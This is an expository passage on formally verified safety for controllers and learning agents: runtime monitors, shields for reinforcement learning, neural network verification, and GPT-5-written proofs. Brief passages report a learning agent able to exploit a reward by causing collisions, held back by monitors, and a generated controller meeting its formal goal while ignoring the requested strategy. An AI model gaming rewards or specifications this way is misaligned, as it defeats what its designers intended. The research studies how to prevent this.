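Some things must still be trusted, including the arithmetic solvers, the cores of two proof assistants, a parser and some definitions that the team translated by hand, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The untrusted controller must also be unable to write to the monitor's memory.

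The team tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a laser sensor accurate to about 3 centimetres. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. With a correct controller, it drove up to the obstacle and stopped. A deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle, which violated the monitor. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed when the obstacle moved away. In simulations, the monitor tolerated small disturbances. It raised an alarm for large ones and for an obstacle that moved maliciously, and the proof no longer applied after such an alarm.

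### The case for proofs about learning systems

Since the controller inside this protective layer can be any program, it can also be one that learns. Platzer had taken up this problem with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which recommended a grant of $200,000. According to the project summary on the institute's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems* page, designers of cars, aircraft and robots that work with people must make sure that these machines do not do more harm than good. A machine in an uncertain world cannot always perform perfectly, but a good design keeps it safe even when it performs poorly.

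The proposal cited ACAS X as a system whose worldwide use justified a laborious proof, and aimed to make such proofs require little enough work to be practical for other systems. Much of the early work went into KeYmaera X itself, including its first open-source release and faster proof tactics, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016). The grant later supported research on reinforcement learning with Nathan Fulton, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon.

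In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer argue that learning systems need proofs of safety. Self-driving cars, they write, have become too complex for testing alone to establish that they are safe. Proof could rule out whole classes of bad behaviour in advance, but it works best on simple, predictable systems, while engineers value learning for its flexibility in situations that nobody predicted. Fulton and Platzer want to combine the assurance of proof with the flexibility of learning.

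Fulton and Platzer also argue that a safety analysis may not ignore a disturbance just because its probability is 5%, since it may still happen at some point on a long drive. If a disturbance has an independent 5% chance of occurring each minute, the chance of meeting it at least once in an hour is about 95%. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high reward, and its theory usually describes the environment by fixed probabilities. Fulton and Platzer leave probabilities to the learning algorithm and prove safety for every disturbance within a stated range, however unlikely.

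### Justified Speculative Control

The verified control envelope and the learning agent have complementary strengths. An envelope usually permits many actions, including useless ones such as never moving, and the proof does not show which action is best. An agent can learn that from experience, but ordinary training may involve many crashes. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined the two in an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control. It works as a shield, a layer that restricts a learned controller to permitted actions. In each control cycle, the algorithm does the following:

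1. It uses the model monitor to check whether the last action and the model together explain the current state.
2. If they do, it uses the controller monitor to remove every action without a safety proof, and the agent chooses among the rest.
3. If they do not, the agent may choose any action at all.
4. The machine carries out the action, and the agent learns from the new state and the reward.

The accompanying theorem states that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, both during and after training. Safety during training matters for a machine that learns on real roads. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm because the proof, which is the same induction as for the car and the wall, uses only the restriction on the agent's choices.

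"Accurate" here means that the model's differential equations allow whatever the environment does after a permitted action. The agent must also observe the entire state directly, without sensor error, and have at least one permitted action in every state.

#### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The agent used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. They counted a run as steady if the car neither crashed nor lost the car it was following.

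| Training steps | Agent | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | shielded | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | shielded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The shield eliminated crashes, as the theorem predicts, but the shielded agent fell behind more often than the ordinary one. After 1,000 steps it lost the leader from 98% of the starting states, compared with 17% for the ordinary agent, which mostly crashed instead. These figures, from Fulton and Platzer's own table, contradict their statement that the shielded agent fell behind much less often. The shielded agent had more steady runs, but among runs without a crash, about 2% were steady for both agents after 1,000 steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that the shield makes learning more efficient, and neither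 agent learned to follow a car well.

They then made the model inaccurate by having the simulator, with a probability of 5%, move the cars 2 units closer together than the model allowed. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the shielded agent now crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states respectively, while the ordinary agent still crashed from more than 10,000 starting states each time.

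In a variant of the algorithm, an agent that has left the modelled states earns a reward for returning to them. The reward depends on how far the observed motion is from the model's prediction. Adding the reward made little difference with 5% disturbances (2 crashes instead of 3) or 25% (16 instead of 18). With 50%, crashes fell from 41 to 34.

These low numbers come from experiments, and no theorem supports them. Once the model monitor fails, the guarantee lapses and the agent may take any action, including one that the controller monitor would have rejected. In ModelPlex on its own, a failed monitor triggers a fallback instead. Fulton and Platzer reason that once the model is wrong, its list of safe actions is no longer proven safe either, so the agent is justified in speculating. But this removes the restriction just when the machine is in a situation that its designers did not foresee.

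### Learning with several models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) addressed this weakness by giving the agent several verified models instead of one. The agent may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. After each action, the algorithm discards the models that are inconsistent with what happened.

For example, suppose a car's brakes decelerate it at either 4 or 8 metres per second squared, and nobody knows which. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 55 metres from an obstacle, and makes a decision every half second. It needs 50 metres to stop with the weak brakes and 25 with the strong ones. Holding its speed for half a second would leave 45 metres, which is safe under the strong-brake model but not under the weak-brake model, so the car has to brake.

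Braking also shows which model is right. If the speed falls to 16 metres per second after half a second, the algorithm discards the weak-brake model, and the car then needs a stopping distance of only 16 metres instead of 32. If the speed falls to 18, the algorithm discards the strong-brake model. The car needs 40.5 metres to stop and has 45.5 left, because it had allowed for weak brakes.

If the car had been far enough away to hold its speed, holding it would have revealed nothing about the brakes, because both models predict the same motion. A second version of the algorithm therefore favours actions that would refute a model, as long as all the remaining models permit them. If such an action is available in every state for each wrong model, the probability that a wrong model remains tends to zero. For some sets of models, no such action exists, and the agent may have to stay cautious indefinitely.

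The designers have to supply the models but need not write each one from scratch. Fulton and Platzer describe automatic updates that change a model, its controller and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the safety margins to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle in the model with one that moves in a circle. A third starts with no model and constructs linear differential equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data. These updates are slow to compute, so they would usually take place before the machine is in use.

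In the paper's cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between training episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the new algorithm never crashed, while Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times and earned less reward. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another vehicle and then met a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models between the two tasks because what the car had learned about the other vehicle did not apply to the pedestrian. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand for these tests, a step VeriPhy was designed to make unnecessary.

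The safety theorem now requires that at least one model in the set is accurate, and that some action is always acceptable to every remaining model. This is a weaker assumption than having a single correct model, but the difficulty returns if all the models are wrong. Once the algorithm has discarded the last one, no monitor is left, and every action is permitted again. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer suggest that the machine might then use an unverified model as a last resort.

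### Other shields and the problem of perception

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues presented a different shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, at the same 2018 conference as Justified Speculative Control. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events, such as "never open the valve before the pump has stopped". The shield corrects the agent only when its chosen action would break the rule. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that temporal logic expresses many such rules concisely, but object that these methods describe the environment in discrete steps and cannot express differential equations, so someone must first reduce the physics to a discrete abstraction. Later researchers developed shields that adapt during use. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer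 (2024) used ModelPlex formulas to verify neural networks before deployment.

All the guarantees for learning agents described so far assume correct values for positions and speeds. A self-driving car has to estimate these from camera images and other sensor data, often with a neural network. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge in *Safe AI for CPS* that specifying correct perception was still an open problem. A formula can include the distance to a wall, but nobody had an agreed formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", and without one it was impossible to prove that a car recognizes pedestrians correctly.

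*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up without Platzer, criticises earlier methods for reading the positions of objects directly from the simulator's memory. Its method instead uses a neural network trained to detect objects in images, and monitors that allow for a limited position error. In four simulated environments, the resulting agent never violated a safety condition during training, while a standard learning algorithm did so thousands of times in each. In one environment, hitting an obstacle created more rubbish for the agent to collect for reward, and the monitors kept the agent from exploiting this. The proof assumes that the detector finds every object that matters for safety and never exceeds the error limit, but the method does not verify this assumption.

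## Neural network controllers, AI-written proofs and the limits of guarantees (2022–2026)

Monitors and shields treat a learned controller as a black box and correct it while the machine runs. This requires a safe fallback action, and some machines have no obvious one. The alternative is to examine the network itself and prove, before deployment, that it never outputs an action a monitor would reject.

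### Proving a network safe before deployment

A neural network controller is a very long formula. It multiplies measurements such as position and speed by numbers fixed in training, adds up the results, and passes them through layers of simple functions. The most common of these, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. KeYmaera X cannot handle formulas this large, and most programs for verifying neural networks do not model the machine's motion.

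Teuber and colleagues divide the work between the two kinds of tool in a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope already proved safe, together with its loop invariant and controller monitor. A network verifier then has to establish one claim: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's output satisfies the monitor. For the car in front of the wall, the claim is

`p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0`

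where v⁺ is the velocity that the network chooses at position p. Suppose T is half a second and a tiny network computes v⁺ = −max(0, 3p − 20). At 10 metres from the wall it chooses −10 metres per second, which leaves the car 5 metres away after half a second. At 30 metres it chooses −70, and the car would hit the wall. Someone who tests only positions below 20 metres finds nothing wrong, whereas a verifier finds that the claim fails for every p of 20 or more.

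If the claim holds, the envelope permits every decision the network makes, so the existing induction proof covers those decisions for any number of control cycles. The verifier never has to analyse the motion. Tools that analyse the network and the physics together usually give guarantees only for a fixed period, often a few seconds.

The claim is harder to check for realistic machines. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions of its inputs. Standard verifiers use this, but they accept only linear conditions arranged in a fixed pattern. A realistic monitor doesn't fit these limits, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed and the monitor combines many conditions with "and" and "or".

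Teuber and colleagues therefore added Mosaic, which breaks such a claim into pieces that standard verifiers can handle. It divides the inputs into regions and gathers the forbidden outputs for each region into a single query, so the verifier does not analyse the same region repeatedly. On their collision-avoidance benchmark, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

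Mosaic also replaces curved boundaries with straight-line approximations, which can cause false alarms. Each alarm lies in a region where the network is linear, so Mosaic can replace the network there with one linear formula and check the original curved condition exactly. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, the procedure always reaches the right answer given enough time.

The benchmark consists of networks that other researchers had trained to issue vertical advisories in the style of ACAS X. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them, one for each advisory that might already be in force, against the safe regions from the earlier ACAS X proof, considering only intruders in level flight. Two networks, for pilots already told "do not climb" or "do not descend", passed, and each check took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions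 each. In one encounter, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network switches to an advisory to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

Even the two successes are narrow. A partial search found counterexamples for both networks when intruders were climbing or descending. The proofs also don't cover cases where the network issues no advisory.

The method is also limited by network size. The largest networks verified had 270 ReLUs, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Other tools can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only tiny neighbourhoods of particular inputs. Teuber and colleagues point out that some controllers, including those for collision avoidance, are small enough for their method.

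### Two networks on a simulated highway

The organisers of a 2025 conference published a specification for a self-driving car on a highway, along with a simulator and trained networks. Prebet and colleagues used it to test proofs, shields and network verification on the same problem.

Their model has two cars in one lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, while the controlled car reacts at least every T seconds and its brakes vary in strength. When the controlled car is behind, the safety condition covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car has only its weakest guaranteed braking. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the controlled car can count on only 5. The front car needs about 56 metres to stop and the controlled car needs 90, so the gap must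 exceed 34 metres. If the controlled car may hold its speed for another second before braking, the gap must be 30 metres longer.

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller obeying such conditions never causes a collision, however long the trip. They then trained a network to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Simulations that started from one state in each region produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The simulator's front cars seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

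The team also ran the network 1,000 times from states where a crash was avoidable, with the front car making an emergency stop and the controlled car's brakes at their weakest. The car crashed in 99.6% of runs when the network controlled it alone. It never crashed with either a monitor that overrides unsafe choices or a shield that picks the permitted action the network ranks highest. Average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

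The simulator's motion differed so much from the model that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. The team therefore checked only whether each state satisfied the invariant, with loosened speed limits. The theorem behind the shield assumes an accurate model, so the absence of crashes is partly an experimental result.

They next trained a smaller network with more emergency stops, starting 80% of training runs from states where a crash was avoidable. It never hit the car ahead in 1,000 test runs with braking front cars. Verification still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with braking front cars.

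#### Which description is right?

In 181 of the crashes in normal traffic, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves cars in small time steps. When the team made the steps finer, braking would have prevented the crash in all 181 cases, but the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all of them.

A more basic difference was that braking always slows a moving car in the written specification, whereas in the simulator's default settings it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and so accelerate. The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own. They followed the written specification, but acknowledge that in other projects the simulator might be right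 and the model wrong.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry discuss such problems in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The challenges they list include modelling an environment with unknown agents and specifying tasks that are hard to define formally, such as recognising a pedestrian. They recommend starting, as Platzer's group does, with a specification for the whole system, such as keeping a minimum distance.

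In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to provide guarantees of a similar form for much more general AI systems. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that nobody has sufficiently accurate models of complex processes such as human biology. The highway study partly supports this objection, because two descriptions of even a single lane of traffic disagreed, but the attempt at a proof also revealed that disagreement.

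### Shields that learn the model

One way to address the modelling problem is to make weaker assumptions. The 2019 algorithm for learning with several models could choose only from a finite list of them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead let a model contain unknown numbers or functions, and the shield narrows their possible values as measurements arrive.

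In one of their examples, a train's controller requests an acceleration u, but the train accelerates at θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and calculates stopping distances from the weakest braking those bounds allow. Suppose the strongest braking command is 1 metre per second squared, θ is known to be at least 0.5, and φ at most 0.1. The train is then guaranteed to slow at 0.4 metres per second squared or more, so it can stop from 20 metres per second within 500 metres. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.8 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed braking becomes 0.75 and the distance falls to 267 metres. The shield can then let the train keep its speed for longer.

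A single dL proof covers all possible values of the bounds. It also requires that tighter bounds never make a state unsafe if it previously counted as safe, since the train might already be in that state.

#### A budget for being wrong

Measurements are noisy, so bounds based on them can be wrong. Feng and colleagues assume the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, and add a margin large enough to make an error very unlikely. For example, if the noise in a measured acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1, a margin of about 0.56 limits the chance of error to one in a hundred million. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the margin to about 0.11.

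Some quantities, such as the slope of a track, change from place to place. A distant measurement needs an extra margin for how much the slope could have changed in between. The best estimate weighs a few nearby measurements against many distant ones, and a learned policy can choose the weights.

The designers set a total allowed probability of failure, typically about one in a million, and each estimate uses up part of it. If each uses one in a hundred million, the shield can make a hundred estimates. When too little remains for another estimate, the shield skips the update and keeps its existing bounds.

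The learned policy must choose which measurements to use without access to their values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable, which would make the stated probability meaningless. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because earlier measurements may have influenced the train's current position.

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer argued against ignoring a disturbance just because its probability is 5%. Adaptive shielding accepts a small probability of failure, but only in estimating the bounds. If the bounds are correct, the proof covers every motion they allow, however unlikely. The accepted probability applies to the whole period of operation, so the risk does not build up with each minute of driving as it does with a recurring 5% disturbance. The guarantee depends on the assumptions about noise. If large errors are more common than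 a normal distribution predicts, or successive errors are related, the real risk could be much higher than one in a million.

### A test on working driving software

Daisuke Ishii, who is not part of Platzer's group, applied its methods to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the part of Autoware that steers a vehicle along a series of waypoints.

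Ishii adapted an existing dL model of a ground robot, in which the controller may choose any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around its path and that it can reach its next waypoint at roughly the intended speed. The model already had such proofs, but they relied on tactics that later versions of KeYmaera X had dropped, so Ishii had to rewrite them.

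Ishii then measured how often the real software behaved like the model, running 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo in a simple simulator and a more detailed one. Ishii divided the recordings into about 2,700 stretches of driving from the simple simulator and about 2,000 from the detailed one. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, 84% of stretches in the simple simulator and 77% in the detailed one met all the model's conditions. All of these stretches reached their waypoints. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the shares fell to 64% and 44%.

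Driving that failed the conditions was not necessarily dangerous, but the proof did not cover it. Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, so the monitors never intervened. The model does not include other vehicles or pedestrians, and the results exclude tasks that produced no recording because Autoware's planning or control failed.

In a 2025 study listed among Platzer's publications, a verified temperature controller ran on real equipment and tolerated inaccuracies in the model.

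### Proofs written by a language model

Even with an accurate model, someone has to write the proof, and few people know how. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) describe a nuclear coolant model whose proof took a human expert three days. They tried to automate this work with OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.

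Their program asks GPT-5 first to analyse the problem and then to write a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the findings so far, with ideas for the next attempt, and writes a new script. This repeats until a proof succeeds or the program reaches its spending limit.

The five test problems were the coolant system, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, an oscillator, and a forest with predators and prey. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full history of its attempts, and all five when it received its own summaries instead. A problem counted as solved if any of eight runs succeeded within a total budget of $24. The cost was between about $6 and $16 per problem.

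In the forest problem, a forestry department must keep both populations above a minimum. It can release more animals, but only at unpredictable intervals that may be arbitrarily long. The prey x and predators y follow the equations

`x' = a·x − b·x·y` and `y' = d·x·y − g·y`

At x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates of change are zero, so the populations stay constant. The department can release just enough animals to reach these levels, and the length of the next interval no longer matters. This works if each population starts at or below its level and its required minimum is no higher than that level. GPT-5 found the strategy and turned it into a 49-line proof, which included a workaround for a KeYmaera X bug that had blocked a valid step.

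#### Writing the controller as well

Kabra and colleagues also used the system to design controllers. The user supplies the model and describes the desired strategy in ordinary language. The program works backwards from the goal, and GPT-5 proposes the conditions that ordinary calculation cannot find, such as loop invariants. An arithmetic solver or KeYmaera X checks each proposal. If a check fails, GPT-5 can attempt a more detailed proof or revise an earlier guess.

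The system produced verified controllers for four of the five problems, with a limit of $10 per problem. Without the detailed proofs and guided revisions, it produced two. In another test, without the initial planning step, it produced three, but one did not follow the strategy the user had asked for. The proof guaranteed that the controller met its formal objective, which did not include that strategy.

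The proofs can be trusted even if GPT-5 is unreliable, because its scripts are tactics outside KeYmaera X's kernel, and a wrong invariant or an invalid step only makes the proof fail. The kernel cannot reject a wrong physical model in the same way. If someone models brakes as twice as strong as the real ones, KeYmaera X can correctly prove the resulting controller safe for that model, but a real car using it may need twice the expected distance to stop. People still wrote the physical models in these experiments. The results suggest that language models can greatly reduce the expert work on proofs, but they leave open who checks that the physical models are right.

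### Checking the numerical tools

Many engineers use reachability tools instead of theorem provers. These tools calculate a region that should contain every possible motion from a given set of starting points. They are fast and largely automatic, but their code is complicated and uses rounded arithmetic. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) let these tools calculate the region and then check it by proof. Programs that solve large logic puzzles already work this way, because checking an answer is easier than verifying the program that found it.

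These tools approximate the motion over each short time step with a polynomial and give a range for the error. For example, if x' = x² and the starting value z is between 1 and 1.25, the polynomial z + z²t approximates the solution for the first eighth of a second. A tool might give an error range of 0.125 in either direction. The checker assumes that the motion stays within this range and uses its rate of change to calculate that the error must lie between about −0.05 and 0.08. Since this is strictly inside the original range, the motion can never reach the edge, and the original range is correct. Qian and Platzer proved that dL can express and prove every correct result of this kind.

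Qian and Platzer tested 17 results from three tools on problems from an annual competition. The checker proved all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection means only that the tool's justification fails; the claimed region might still be correct. But the rejections led them to actual errors in both tools. For x' = x² starting at 1, the exact value after an eighth of a second is 8/7, and the solver behind JuliaReach gave an upper bound about two millionths too low. Flow* declared a condition safe although one exact solution violated it by about 5 parts in 100 million. Errors this small would rarely matter in practice, but the tools are supposed to rule out any error.

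The checker that produced these results runs in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant. Qian and Platzer also built a version in KeYmaera X, but it was far too slow. On one problem, it took 459 seconds to check 10 of the 10,001 time steps, while the Lean version checked all of them in 103 seconds. The Lean version is fast because it runs compiled code, so its users must also trust the compiler. Qian and Platzer used an AI model to help write both checkers, and proved in Lean that the Lean version accepts only true claims.

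A similar division of labour may help KeYmaera X handle larger systems. In another 2025 paper on Platzer's list, Jonathan Hellwig and colleagues used fast numerical algorithms to find regions in which a controller can keep a machine indefinitely. The algorithms also produced compact evidence, which KeYmaera X could check quickly without doing calculations too demanding for it to complete.
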